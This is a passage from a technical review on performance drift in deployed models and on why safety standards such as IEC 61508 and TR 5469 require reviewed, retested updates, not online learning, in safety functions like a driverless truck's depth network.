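Calibration declined earlier and more consistently than ranking. When staff act on a fixed risk threshold, a model that ranks patients well can still put too many or too few of them above it. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patient population. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the missing inputs included recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. The study covers only one healthcare organisation. It also shows associations, so it can't establish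 that missing and late inputs caused the decline.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 27.8 million observations from the US Veterans Health Administration. It examined an algorithm with fixed coefficients that estimates a patient's risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Performance showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, then declined suddenly. By the December 2020 scores, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalised or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Overall accuracy stayed stable, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change.

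Most of that fall occurred because the outcome became less common during the pandemic, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, while the high-risk group remained the top tenth. Even if the algorithm had continued to find the same share of true cases, the 18.3% would have dropped to about 14.4%. The algorithm ranked patients nearly as well as before, but those it labeled high-risk were less likely to have the outcome.

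In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on January data from a 660-megawatt power plant to estimate the pressure difference across an air preheater. The networks explained about 98% of the variance in test data. On April data, both failed between the 7th and the 10th, with failure defined as a daily error more than twice the test error three times in a row. The measured variables had shifted greatly since January, with population stability index (PSI) values from 1.89 to 23.15. But the interval between readings had also changed from ten minutes to eight, so drift in the plant itself may not explain the whole failure.

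Sometimes the model still works but its inputs stop arriving. When somebody changed the description of a series of scans at the Mayo Clinic, the routing software no longer recognised the series. One algorithm's weekly runs dropped to zero, which Cook and colleagues noticed because they count the runs.

Models degrade at different rates. On dated satellite images, *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) reports acceptable performance for about five years on average, with significant drift only after about six. *Drift Happens* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The features that make a model most accurate in its training period are the most closely tied to that period and degrade first, so the model that scores best before release may degrade faster than one that scores lower. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations,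 but cautions that this doesn't predict how many pathology tools will degrade. The evidence supports monitoring every model more strongly than it supports retraining every model on a fixed schedule.

### What to do once drift is found

The quickest response is to narrow the permitted operating conditions. The IET says that a system should be used only in environments and contexts where it has been validated. If the trucks have been running at 3 m/s on a margin meant for 2 m/s, lowering their speed limit to 2 m/s removes the concept drift without changing the network. The old test results then apply again, although the warehouse moves fewer goods.

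Operators can also withdraw the function. When changes to the Mayo Clinic's computer systems cut off the images going to a prostate-outlining algorithm, the clinic retired the algorithm because an alternative was already in use. Withdrawal is harder for the truck, which can't run driverless without its protective stop. The operator would have to park the truck or give it another verified way of detecting people.

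Retraining offline changes the model itself, but the new version must go through the release cycle and be retested. At the power plant, retraining on recent data did not always restore the original accuracy. The typical error was 0.038 in the original tests and between 0.038 and 0.067 after retraining, depending on the method and the amount of data. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration, which adjusts only the outputs, for small and frequent shifts, and retraining for large and lasting ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the root cause before retraining, since the cause may be a faulty scanner rather than an outdated model.

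The remaining option is to let the model adapt online.

### The argument for adapting in service

Freezing a model preserves its parameters, but those parameters were tested only under certain conditions. Once the conditions change, the tests no longer cover the situation in which the frozen model is operating. An online learner's updated parameters are untested too, but they at least reflect the conditions it is working in. Freezing is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, which is the strongest reason for letting a safety-related model learn in service.

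Online learning can also be faster than offline retraining. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) concerns process plants, where software estimates quantities that instruments don't measure continuously. It may take hours or days to collect new samples, analyse them in a laboratory and retrain the model after the feedstock changes. In the meantime, biased estimates can affect control and alarms. The paper proposes limited corrections to the original model's output, which are reduced or dropped when the records are unclear or the signals conflict.

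A centrally released model also has to suit every warehouse, whereas an online learner can adapt to the lighting and floors of one. Any training set will miss some conditions. The National Academies conclude that many safety-critical systems need to keep detecting new situations, collecting data and retraining. Engineers can do this offline, but the first truck to meet a new situation has to handle it before the retraining is finished.

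In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show how fast adaptation can be. They applied fog, brightness changes and noise to recorded driving data and let driving models adapt without being given the correct answers. Each update took 19.9 milliseconds on average and could change 0.11% of the parameters. It was designed to make the model more confident about its surroundings and to bring its earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car actually went. On average, adaptation recovered 36.4% of the lost trajectory accuracy and reversed 30.0% of the increase in collision rate.

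This improvement still left about 70% of the added collision rate. The method keeps only updates that improve the earlier position prediction. This check doesn't measure collision risk, so a model could predict its own car's path better and still fail to detect a pedestrian. The models also didn't control the cars in the recordings, and their parameters returned to the original values after each scene or sample. The results therefore don't show how a model would behave after adapting all day, and Fang and colleagues warn that small errors can compound.

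The main objection to online adaptation is that detecting drift doesn't show that an automatic correction is right. Suppose a forklift nudges the board at the charging dock 10 cm closer to the truck. The network correctly estimates 2.9 metres, but the truck's reference distance is still 3 metres, so CUSUM typically raises an alarm at the second reading. An automatic correction would then make an accurate network wrong by adding 10 cm to every estimate, so a person 1.5 metres away would seem to be 1.6 metres away.

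Sadeghian and colleagues note that a detector that monitors the error rate may not distinguish corrupted data from real concept drift, and that adapting to corrupted data is "an error rather than a repair". They built a system that retrains only after several checks, tries each new version on part of the live data and can roll it back. They compared it with six simpler policies on 13 data streams, with mixed results. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the total score on 11 of the 13 streams. Even on the stream designed to test corrupted inputs, policies that simply retrained did better.

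These results support quick adaptation where errors do little harm and are about equally serious. The score counted every wrong prediction the same, so on a truck, failing to detect a person would count the same as stopping needlessly. That score is unsuitable for a safety function, because a policy may improve average accuracy by getting many easy cases right while getting a few dangerous ones wrong.

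A truck can slow down after an alarm before anyone knows the cause, because this reduces the danger whether the camera has slipped, the lens is dirty or somebody has moved the board. Adding 10 cm to every distance is right only if the network's estimates are 10 cm too short, which can't be determined from the alarm alone.

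## What functional safety requires before a changed system returns to service

Before a correction is installed on the trucks, someone must check whether the network's estimates are 10 cm too short and what else the correction would change. Clause 7.8 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, sets out a procedure for this. The clause covers changes to safety-related software already in service.

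The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015) turns the standard's software requirements into numbered targets and lists the evidence an assessor should look for under each. CASS stands for Conformity Assessment of Safety-related Systems, and targets 35 to 38 deal with modification. The guide covers software in devices such as smart sensors and programmable controllers, which are much simpler than a driverless truck, but the standard's clause 7.8 applies to both.

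### From a request to a new release

The manufacturer needs a written modification procedure before it changes anything. Under that procedure, an engineer who wants to retrain the depth network files a request stating the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. For the reflective jackets, the main hazard is that a truck hits a person whose distance the network has overestimated. Assessors check that each request has a date and a unique number and refers to an impact analysis. Records in an ordinary bug-tracking system are acceptable evidence.

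In the impact analysis, engineers work out which software would change, which other software the change would affect, which documents need updating and which tests to run. Retraining replaces one file, which holds the network's parameters. But the software that builds the three-dimensional view uses the network's depth image, and the check for people in the truck's path uses that view, so retraining affects both even though nobody edits them. The emergency stop button is unaffected because it doesn't use the depth image.

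With an ordinary program, engineers can do much of this analysis before writing any code, by tracing which functions use which. With a network, they can list what depends on its output, but they can't see how the output will change until they have trained a candidate and compared it with the old version. Training a candidate first doesn't break the rules, because the 61508 Association applies the ban on unauthorised changes to "operational software", which doesn't include a candidate on a development computer.

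Somebody then has to authorise the change. The guide places approval at two points, when the request comes in and when the impact analysis is complete. The second approval matters more for a network, because by then there is a candidate network to judge. The approver weighs the hazards the change would remove against any it would introduce. For example, a network that has learnt to treat shiny surfaces as close might make trucks brake hard in front of pallets wrapped in plastic film, and a load could topple. The approver can also refuse the change and lower the trucks' speed limit instead.

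If the change affects functional safety, the work returns to an earlier phase of the software's lifecycle, which runs from specification through design and testing to operation. Which phase depends on how the fault arose. TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, notes that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces a formal specification of behaviour. Suppose the fault involves reflective jackets. If the data requirements never mentioned them, engineers have to amend the requirements. If the requirements were right but people labelled the images wrongly, the work can restart at labelling. If nobody thought of reflective clothing during the hazard analysis, the work restarts there, and other shiny clothing probably needs attention too.

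Re-verification covers both the changed network and the affected software around it. TR 5469 suggests four checks on the test data:

- The data include every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis.
- They cover the reasonable variations of each scenario.
- There are enough of them, and they are diverse enough.
- The network's results stay stable when an input varies in ways that shouldn't matter.

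Variations for the jackets might include colour, lighting, and people who are crouching or half hidden. Testing only jackets would not be enough, because training data that engineers add to address one risk can also affect how the network handles others.

Regression testing repeats the tests that the old version passed, to find anything that has become worse. The IET suggests automating these tests and judging the results against the original pass criteria. But the original tests missed the jackets, so the engineers also have to write new tests.

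The 61508 Association expects the modification procedure to include regression testing and revalidation of the complete system, both to an extent that depends on the SIL. Revalidation takes place on the complete truck, and might include a test in which a dummy in a reflective jacket moves out from behind a rack. The plan for the change has to name the people who will implement, approve and validate it, and give evidence that they are competent. It also has to cover every installed copy of the software. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, a few will be under repair on release day, and the planners should decide whether those trucks may return to work with the old network.

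The last requirement is a set of configuration records, which identify exactly what is in each version. The checklist that accompanies the guide (The 61508 Association, 2016) includes source code, test plans, test results and all tools that developers use to create or test the software. For the depth network, these tools include the training program and the converter that rounds the parameters. The records should also include the training images and labels, since they serve as a specification.

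The manufacturer must be able to rebuild earlier versions and keep master copies for as long as the released software is in use. Training usually involves random choices, and a second run on the same images may give slightly different parameters, so it is safer to archive the finished parameter file as well as the means of producing it. When the file is installed on a truck, it must completely replace the old version. TR 5469 adds that designers need to consider when it is safe to install an update and how to detect one that has failed.

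### How the demands vary with SIL

The steps are the same at every SIL, but the evidence must be stronger at higher ones. The guide repeats an informal scale of rigour from the standard. At the lowest level, engineers may rely largely on judgement, as in a field trial without fixed pass marks. The middle level requires objective acceptance criteria, and the top level requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The guide also sets out how independent reviewers should be of the people doing the work, and the checklist covers how much of the code each module's tests should execute.

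| SIL | Minimum rigour | Recommended reviewers | Code that module tests should execute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Judgement, with few or no objective criteria | An independent person | Every entry point |
| 2 | The same as SIL 1 | An independent person or department, depending on the project | Every statement |
| 3 | Objective criteria, where available | An independent department or organisation, depending on the project | Every branch |
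| 4 | The highest available | An independent organisation | Every condition within each decision |

The truck's protective stop is at SIL 2 in this example, so tests chosen by judgement and reviewed by an independent colleague could meet the informal minimum. This seems too weak for a neural network. Engineers can judge whether an ordinary program has had enough tests partly by reading its code, but reading code reveals very little about a trained network. A manufacturer would do better to adopt the SIL 3 practice and set pass marks in advance, such as a maximum distance error for each type of scene.

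The code coverage figures are even less useful after retraining. The retrained network runs the same code with different weights, and TR 5469 notes that deep networks don't typically contain branching statements. Running a handful of images through the network might execute every line, and the coverage would be the same for a good network and a dangerous one. Coverage of the possible inputs matters much more, but TR 5469 says it can be difficult to achieve. It also describes formal proof of a whole AI application as hardly possible, so the truck's network can't reach the top level of rigour.

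### Why online learning leaves no time for the procedure

If each truck learned online and updated its depth network once a second, it would make 86,400 changes a day, and the fleet would make 86.4 million. Even an enormous safety department could not review that many. The main problem, however, is that the procedure requires work after somebody proposes a change and before it takes effect, and an online learner has no interval between the two.

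| Step | Offline retraining | Online learning | Is there a moment for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request that names the hazards | An engineer files it after studying the jacket images | A measured error triggers the update | No |
| Impact analysis | Engineers trace the dependencies and compare a candidate with the old network | The algorithm calculates the change and applies it at once | No |
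| Authorisation | A named person accepts or refuses the change | Nobody sees the change before it takes effect | No |
| Return to an earlier lifecycle phase | Engineers amend the data requirements or the labels | The truck stays in operation | No |
| Re-verification of changed and affected software | Engineers test the candidate and the software that uses its output | The next image goes straight through the new parameters | No |
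| Revalidation and regression testing | Engineers test a complete truck away from the public | The truck is already working among people | No |
| Configuration records | The manufacturer archives the data, tools and parameters | The truck can log its own updates | Yes, during or after the change |

Record keeping is the only step still possible, and even that takes some effort. One version of a network with 20 million four-byte parameters takes up 80 megabytes, so saving a version every second would require almost seven terabytes a day on each truck. The truck could instead store the inputs and recalculate the parameters later, provided its calculations are exactly repeatable. Either record would help investigators after an accident but would not have stopped an unsafe change from taking effect.

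The engineers approved the learning algorithm before release. That approval can cover everything the algorithm later does in the one-parameter brake controller, but not in the depth network, where it would mean approving millions of future versions that nobody has examined.

The IET recommends considering a "dynamic risk assessment" for AI components that change as they learn, together with regular monitoring and adjustment. The idea comes from building sites and factories, where a crew may hold a short briefing just before work starts to review how conditions have changed. This would be useful, but it can't replace the missing steps, because such a briefing relies on people being able to see the hazards, such as a wet floor. A supervisor at the start of a shift can't see what last night's parameter updates will do when somebody steps out from behind a rack.

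### The objection that this is bureaucracy

Someone who wants the jacket problem fixed may find this procedure frustrating, because if it takes six weeks, 1,000 trucks will keep running a network with a known fault during that time.

The amount of work depends on the change, however. According to The 61508 Association, only modifications that affect functional safety send the work back to an earlier phase. Suppose the manufacturer wants to correct a spelling mistake on the fleet manager's screen. An engineer checks that nothing in the safety part of the truck reads that text, records the finding, gets approval and tests the screen, which might take an hour in all.

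An impact analysis can also reduce how much engineers have to retest when a change does affect safety. Retraining the depth network doesn't alter how quickly the truck slows once it receives a stop signal, so the brake test results remain valid. The results from testing the three-dimensional view software on its own may also remain valid if the new depth images have the same format and range of values as the old ones, but engineers still have to test that software together with the new network.

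The analysis is less helpful inside the network, where the same parameters contribute to many different outputs, so engineers can seldom show that retraining has left some of its behaviour untouched. They therefore have to repeat most of the network's own tests, even if they added only a few hundred training images. The objection is strongest here, and automated regression tests are the best practical answer to it.

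The manufacturer also has to compare the harm from delaying an update with the harm from releasing a bad one. At worst, the fleet would have just under nine dangerous failures a year under SIL 2. Even if the new network would prevent all of them, a six-week delay would lead to only about one. If the manufacturer skipped the procedure and the update made dangerous failures ten times as frequent, the fleet would have about 1.5 extra failures a week, or about 15 if nobody noticed for ten weeks.

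On these figures, skipping the procedure would be better only if fewer than about one update in 16 were that bad. The estimate is rough, and it assumes that the tests would catch every bad update. But it also assumes that a good update prevents every failure, and it ignores the option of running the trucks more slowly during the six weeks. Both of these simplifications favor skipping the procedure.

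### Which AI may learn in service

IEC 61508 was not written with machine learning in mind. TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It offers its own example classification, with one scale for the technology and another for its use.

The technology scale has three classes. AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce risk enough. For Class III, no such methods were known when the document was published in January 2024. Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

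The other scale has six usage levels. The definitions and learning rules in this table come from TR 5469, and the truck examples are illustrations.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example on or around the truck | Permitted learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The depth network | Offline only |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions, as in diagnostics | A model that reports a dirty lens to a technician | Offline only |
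| B1 | In a development tool, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes part of the stop function | Offline only |
| B2 | In a development tool, where no automatic decision is possible | A tool that suggests test scenes to an engineer | Offline only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to influence it indirectly | The route planner | Offline only |
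| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it can't affect it | A label reader that only records which parcels are on board | Offline or online |

The rules on learning are in two footnotes to the original table and apply by usage level, regardless of class. Even a Class I algorithm, which engineers can assess fully with existing methods, may learn only offline at levels A1 to C, while a Class III model that nobody can explain may learn online at level D. The ban on online learning therefore depends only on whether the AI can affect the safety function, not on how hard neural networks are to understand.

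This makes the table simple to apply, but possibly too strict. If the adaptive brake controller counts as AI, the table rules out its online learning, even if engineers have verified its whole range. The safety benefit of this is hard to see. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the approved design already includes every permitted value, and that moving between them is not a modification.

Engineers can sometimes change the usage level by changing the design. For an AI system that is hard to test, TR 5469 suggests separating the risks from the AI's influence, which in effect moves the system to level C. The truck's designers might add a laser scanner that stops the truck without using the depth network. They could then treat the network as an aid to smoother driving, though it would still be limited to offline learning. Like the route planner, a badly adapted network could increase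 the demands on the scanner. To reach level D, the designers would also have to rule out that kind of indirect effect. TR 5469 gives the example of isolation by a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer apart. A hypervisor protects the safety function's memory and computing time, but it doesn't control where the truck goes.

### Changes planned in advance

An annex to TR 5469 reviews how each measure that IEC 61508-3 lists for modification applies to AI. Nearly all carry over unchanged, including re-verification of changed and affected modules, regression validation, configuration management, and tracing requirements to the modification plan. Revalidation of the complete system is also appropriate, "depending on the impact of a change".

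The annex adds most to impact analysis. Engineers should consider whether the AI still suits its setting, as well as whether the new version is correct. They should also anticipate events that could prompt a change, such as an anomaly in service or demands on the system that change as it ages. They can foresee these events during development and so include them in the original safety plan, for example by defining a protocol for changing the model and the actions to take each time. TR 5469 says elsewhere that assessment of update procedures should begin at the earliest stages of system design.

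Before the first sale, the truck's manufacturer could write a modification protocol. In it, the manufacturer would state that it expects to retrain the depth network every quarter, what data it will use, which tests each version has to pass and who signs the release. Engineers then don't have to design the process again for each retraining, though each version still has to go through it.

The annex includes "explicitly planned continuous changes" in its list of foreseeable events. Read together with the footnotes on usage levels, this phrase more plausibly means a planned series of releases than permission for online learning. The annex makes a similar distinction in its comment on dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while it runs. It describes a robot's own learning as a dynamic reconfiguration of its weights, in contrast to regular updates, which people manage through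 a process. It leaves the treatment of dynamic reconfiguration to future editions of IEC 61508.

### When the standards do not fit

A manufacturer may find that part of its system can't meet the existing requirements. The IET gives an order of fallbacks for this, which it takes from TR 5469:

1. Apply the existing functional safety standards wherever possible, at least to the parts of the system that suit them.
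2. Where that isn't possible, identify safety principles equivalent to those behind the standards, and justify the equivalence in the safety argument.
3. Where that isn't possible either, restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety.

Much of the truck falls under the first option, including the software that builds the three-dimensional view and the libraries that run the network, but the trained network needs the second. For instance, the standards use code review to find mistakes that testing might miss. An independent audit of the training images and labels could serve the same purpose, but the manufacturer would have to explain why the audit was as effective as code review.

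Online learning in the depth network does not satisfy the first option because it skips the modification procedure. To use the second, the manufacturer would need a substitute for an impact analysis and a retest before every update. The most plausible substitute is to show before release that no permitted update could make the truck unsafe, but testing the network alone cannot show this. That leaves the third option, which the IET says may involve safeguards around the AI or human oversight. The IET also acknowledges that there was no agreement on good practice when it wrote in 2024, so a manufacturer who chooses the second option has few precedents to follow.

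### The third edition of IEC 61508 and TS 22440

New standards could change some of these requirements. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 of the third edition on 1 June 2026, and voting on it closed on 13 November. The 2010 edition applies until the new one comes out.

The third edition keeps the software modification procedure, which is still clause 7.8 in IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, and strengthens the requirements around it. Among the significant changes to Part 3, IEC lists new requirements on regression testing and a new table of management activities, including traceability, that continue throughout the software lifecycle. The changes to Part 1 include more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who carry out assurance work. A manufacturer that retrains a network every quarter will have to meet all of these requirements repeatedly.

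The new edition also addresses AI directly, using the term "software technology class". IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 covers Class I software by itself and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. Under the draft, SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. So a truck's computer could meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 even if nobody could justify the network running on it.

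Neither list of changes includes a rule on learning in operation, so neither exempts an online learner from the modification procedure or gives it a special procedure. For Class II software, such as the depth network, any more specific rule would have to come from TS 22440.

According to the IET, ISO and IEC approved work on TS 22440 in September 2023 to turn TR 5469 into preliminary requirements. This is a step up from guidance because a manufacturer can claim to meet a technical specification. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the specification covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It is for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that it contains specific details on machine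 learning.

This scope doesn't mention learning in operation either. The second subject could cover a learning component behind a separate conventional safeguard, the arrangement that the IET's third option leads to. In 2024 the IET gave 2026 as the planned publication date, but the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft that April. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, manufacturers of Class II systems will have a new standard that relies on an unfinished document. For now, the footnotes in TR 5469 are the most explicit guidance from ISO and IEC on whether a safety-related system may learn online.

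## Why the effects of a model update are hard to confine

An impact analysis assumes that a change affects only some parts of the software. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that program edits are often local, whereas most network updates change weights across one or more layers, the successive stages of the calculation.

The truck's depth network processes every image with the same weights, so changing them to correct its outputs for reflective jackets also changes its outputs for other images.

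### Two people and one shared weight

Suppose a very small model estimates a person's distance in metres as

d = 1.4 + wx

Here x is the brightness of the person's clothing relative to the background, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter), and w is the only weight that training can change. The truck stops if d is below 1.5. Two people each stand 1.2 metres away, one in a reflective jacket (x = 1) and one in dark overalls (x = −1).

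When w is 0.2, the model gets the overalls exactly right but puts the jacket at 1.6 metres, so the truck doesn't stop for it. Engineers then apply one gradient step using only the jacket image. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times x, or 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With a step size of 1, w falls from 0.2 to −0.2.

| Person, 1.2 metres away | Estimate before the step | Estimate after the step |
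| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective jacket | 1.6 m, truck doesn't stop | 1.2 m, truck stops |
| Dark overalls | 1.2 m, truck stops | 1.6 m, truck doesn't stop |

The step corrects the jacket perfectly and creates the same fault for the overalls, which played no part in the calculation. In a network with many weights, a small step made to correct input 1 changes the output for input 2 by approximately

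−η e₁ ∇f(x₁) · ∇f(x₂)

Here η is the step size, e₁ is the error on input 1, and ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for input x depends on each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The second output stays the same only if this sum is zero, as it would be if the two inputs depended on entirely different weights. That is unlikely with millions of shared weights. Engineers can calculate the sum only for images they have collected.

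The example has a solution, because any w between −0.1 and 0.1 makes the truck stop for both people. Training on both images together leads to w = 0, where the model puts each person at 1.4 metres. The estimate for the person in overalls, which was exact before, is now 20 cm too long, but the truck still stops for both people. Training can find this compromise only if the training set includes the overalls image.

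TR 5469, as reissued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, describes this as non-separable behaviour. In conventional safety software, engineers match each risk from the hazard analysis with one or more mitigations. They usually design these not to interfere with each other, so they can verify each one separately. When the mitigation is a set of training images, its influence on the model is uncertain and engineers can't test it on its own. Adding images of reflective jackets may weaken the protection that earlier images gave to people in dark clothing. An impact analysis that lists only "reflective jackets" as affected would therefore describe the intended change but could miss much of the actual change.

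### Regressions between versions

A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide regressions. If the old depth network misjudged 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one misjudges 60, retraining may have fixed 40 scenes and broken none, or fixed 90 and broken 50.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They measured negative flips in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%. But 4.89% of all the photographs were negative flips, so ResNet-50 must have corrected ResNet-18's errors on about 9.3%.

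Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when its design and training data stay the same. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same photographs, the error rate barely changed, but on 6.44% of photographs the first model was right and the second was wrong. Two copies of a larger network that differed only in their random starting weights had the same accuracy, 78.3%, but on roughly one photograph in ten, only one of them was right.

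Language models show the same effect. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They always took each model's most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The last column of this selection gives percentages of the old version's right answers only, so they are higher than they would be on Yan's measure.

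| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Old right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH, competition mathematics | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | HumanEval, programming | +6.1 | 12 of 115 (10.4%) |

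Some of the multiple-choice losses probably come from lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the losses on the mathematics tests, where the models had to produce the answer themselves. The Mistral models were already poor at MATH, so their 55% is a bad guide to stronger models. The Llama result is more informative, because the model improved greatly but still got wrong a fifth of what it used to get right.

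These models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones regress too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Regression rates declined gradually but did not disappear across Gemini Flash 3.5 to 3.8, which Google released within three and a half months in 2026. One standard prompt also caused far more regressions than another in nearly every model family, so a low rate measured in one use may not hold in a different use.

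Engineers could focus their retesting if they could predict which cases would flip. In classifiers, flips typically occur near decision boundaries, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). For the truck, this suggests retesting scenes where the estimated distance is close to the stopping limit. That is a sensible start, but in the worked example the result for the overalls flipped even though they were 30 cm inside the limit.

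Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including low confidence and large shifts in the output probabilities, but none worked reliably across tasks and updates. They scored each sign by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The old model's confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. The new model's confidence scored at least 0.82 on MMLU-Pro when the researchers included only questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that filter, it scored at most 0.63, and the filter can't be used in deployment because nobody knows which of the old answers were right.

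Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of three trials, because the old model also gave wrong answers to questions that the new one could answer.

An update can make a network less robust on an input that it still classifies correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which small adversarial changes to particular inputs cause errors, although the old version withstood the same changes. Repeating the old tests on unaltered images would miss this.

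### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining can cause scattered regressions even when engineers include all the old data, and retraining on new data alone can do far more damage. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes catastrophic forgetting as a dramatic change in a network's trained behaviour after retraining on data with a different distribution. In the worked example, further training on the jacket would leave w at −0.2, and the error on the overalls would never shrink because the overalls don't contribute to the gradient.

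It is practical for a manufacturer to mix old data into training at its office, but this is harder for a truck that learns online. A truck that spent a month in a cold store would train only on images from there, unless it also kept older images and continued to train on them.

Keeping the old data in training doesn't prevent every loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained one network on 500 categories of photographs and another on those 500 plus 500 new ones. On the original categories, the error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%, and 8.05% of the photographs went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. The second network was trained on all the old categories, so this isn't forgetting in the strict sense, and part of the loss comes from having twice as many categories to confuse. But it affects users of the old categories in much the same way. Starting from the old network's weights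 instead of from scratch didn't eliminate these new errors.

Engineers would benefit from a way to estimate forgetting from the size of an update. One candidate is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. Sheng and Lu describe two 2025 studies that disagree about how well it predicts forgetting after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Shenfeld and colleagues found it a strong and consistent predictor, but Chen and colleagues found its value limited and inconsistent. Both studies looked at average losses, so even if Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the truck's engineers couldn't use the KL divergence to find out which people the network had forgotten.

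### Assurance in proportion to the change

Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that engineers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect a model, so current practice would require a full new assessment and a new safety case after relearning. They had earlier developed AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component. With an approach they call transfer assurance, they aim to keep the effort of reassessment in proportion to the change.

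Before the first release, engineers go through the safety case looking for assumptions that could stop being true, and build monitors for them. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, would have a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess how the change affects the safety case, a step that Picardi and colleagues don't expect to automate. They may restrict where the system operates and leave the model unchanged. If the model does need retraining, engineers choose a method that keeps as much of the old evidence valid as possible, and repeat only some of the AMLAS activities.

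After an update, it is difficult to decide which safety evidence is still valid. Picardi and colleagues suggest that engineers may not need to reassess the old data or the "frozen" portions of the model. The argument about data is persuasive. If an audit has confirmed the labels on 100,000 images, adding 300 new ones doesn't make those labels wrong. It is harder to justify skipping the frozen portions, because the truck's safety requirements concern the estimated distance, which also depends on the changed layers. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally.

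*Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a recheck that needs fewer model requests on AI agents that operate desktop software. These agents use "skills", small programs that choose which part of the screen a model should look at before it clicks. A skill that helps one model may hinder the next, so each skill needs another check after a model change. A full recheck takes two to four model requests per task. The alternative, replay, takes one request and shows the new model the screen views that the old model chose.

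In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, replay worked at least as well as the more elaborate partial rechecks for deciding which skills to keep. But no skill clearly changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, in either of the two model changes they studied. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore couldn't show whether replay detects the changes that rechecking is meant to find.

### Freezing layers and adding small modules

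Engineers can also try to limit what an update changes, most simply by freezing most layers and retraining only the last one or two. This works for a network of any size, and it guarantees that the frozen layers compute exactly what they did before. If another function, such as a label reader, takes its input directly from those layers, the update can't affect it. The distance estimate can still change, because it depends on the retrained layers. In the worked example, most of the formula was frozen too, but changing one weight was enough to make the truck miss somebody.

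Ugare and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for updates that change only the last layer's weights. It applies if engineers have already proved a property of the old network with some margin to spare. For a property of a single output, the same proof still works as long as

size of the change ≤ margin ÷ largest possible input to the last layer

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and the size of the layer's input is calculated the same way from its values. Suppose engineers have proved that the estimated distance stays below 1.5 metres for a set of images, with 0.3 metres to spare, and that the size of the last layer's input never exceeds 20. The size of the change can then be at most 0.3 / 20 = 0.015. If the layer has 100 weights, each could change by 0.0015. This may be enough to allow for rounding, but probably not to teach the network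 about jackets.

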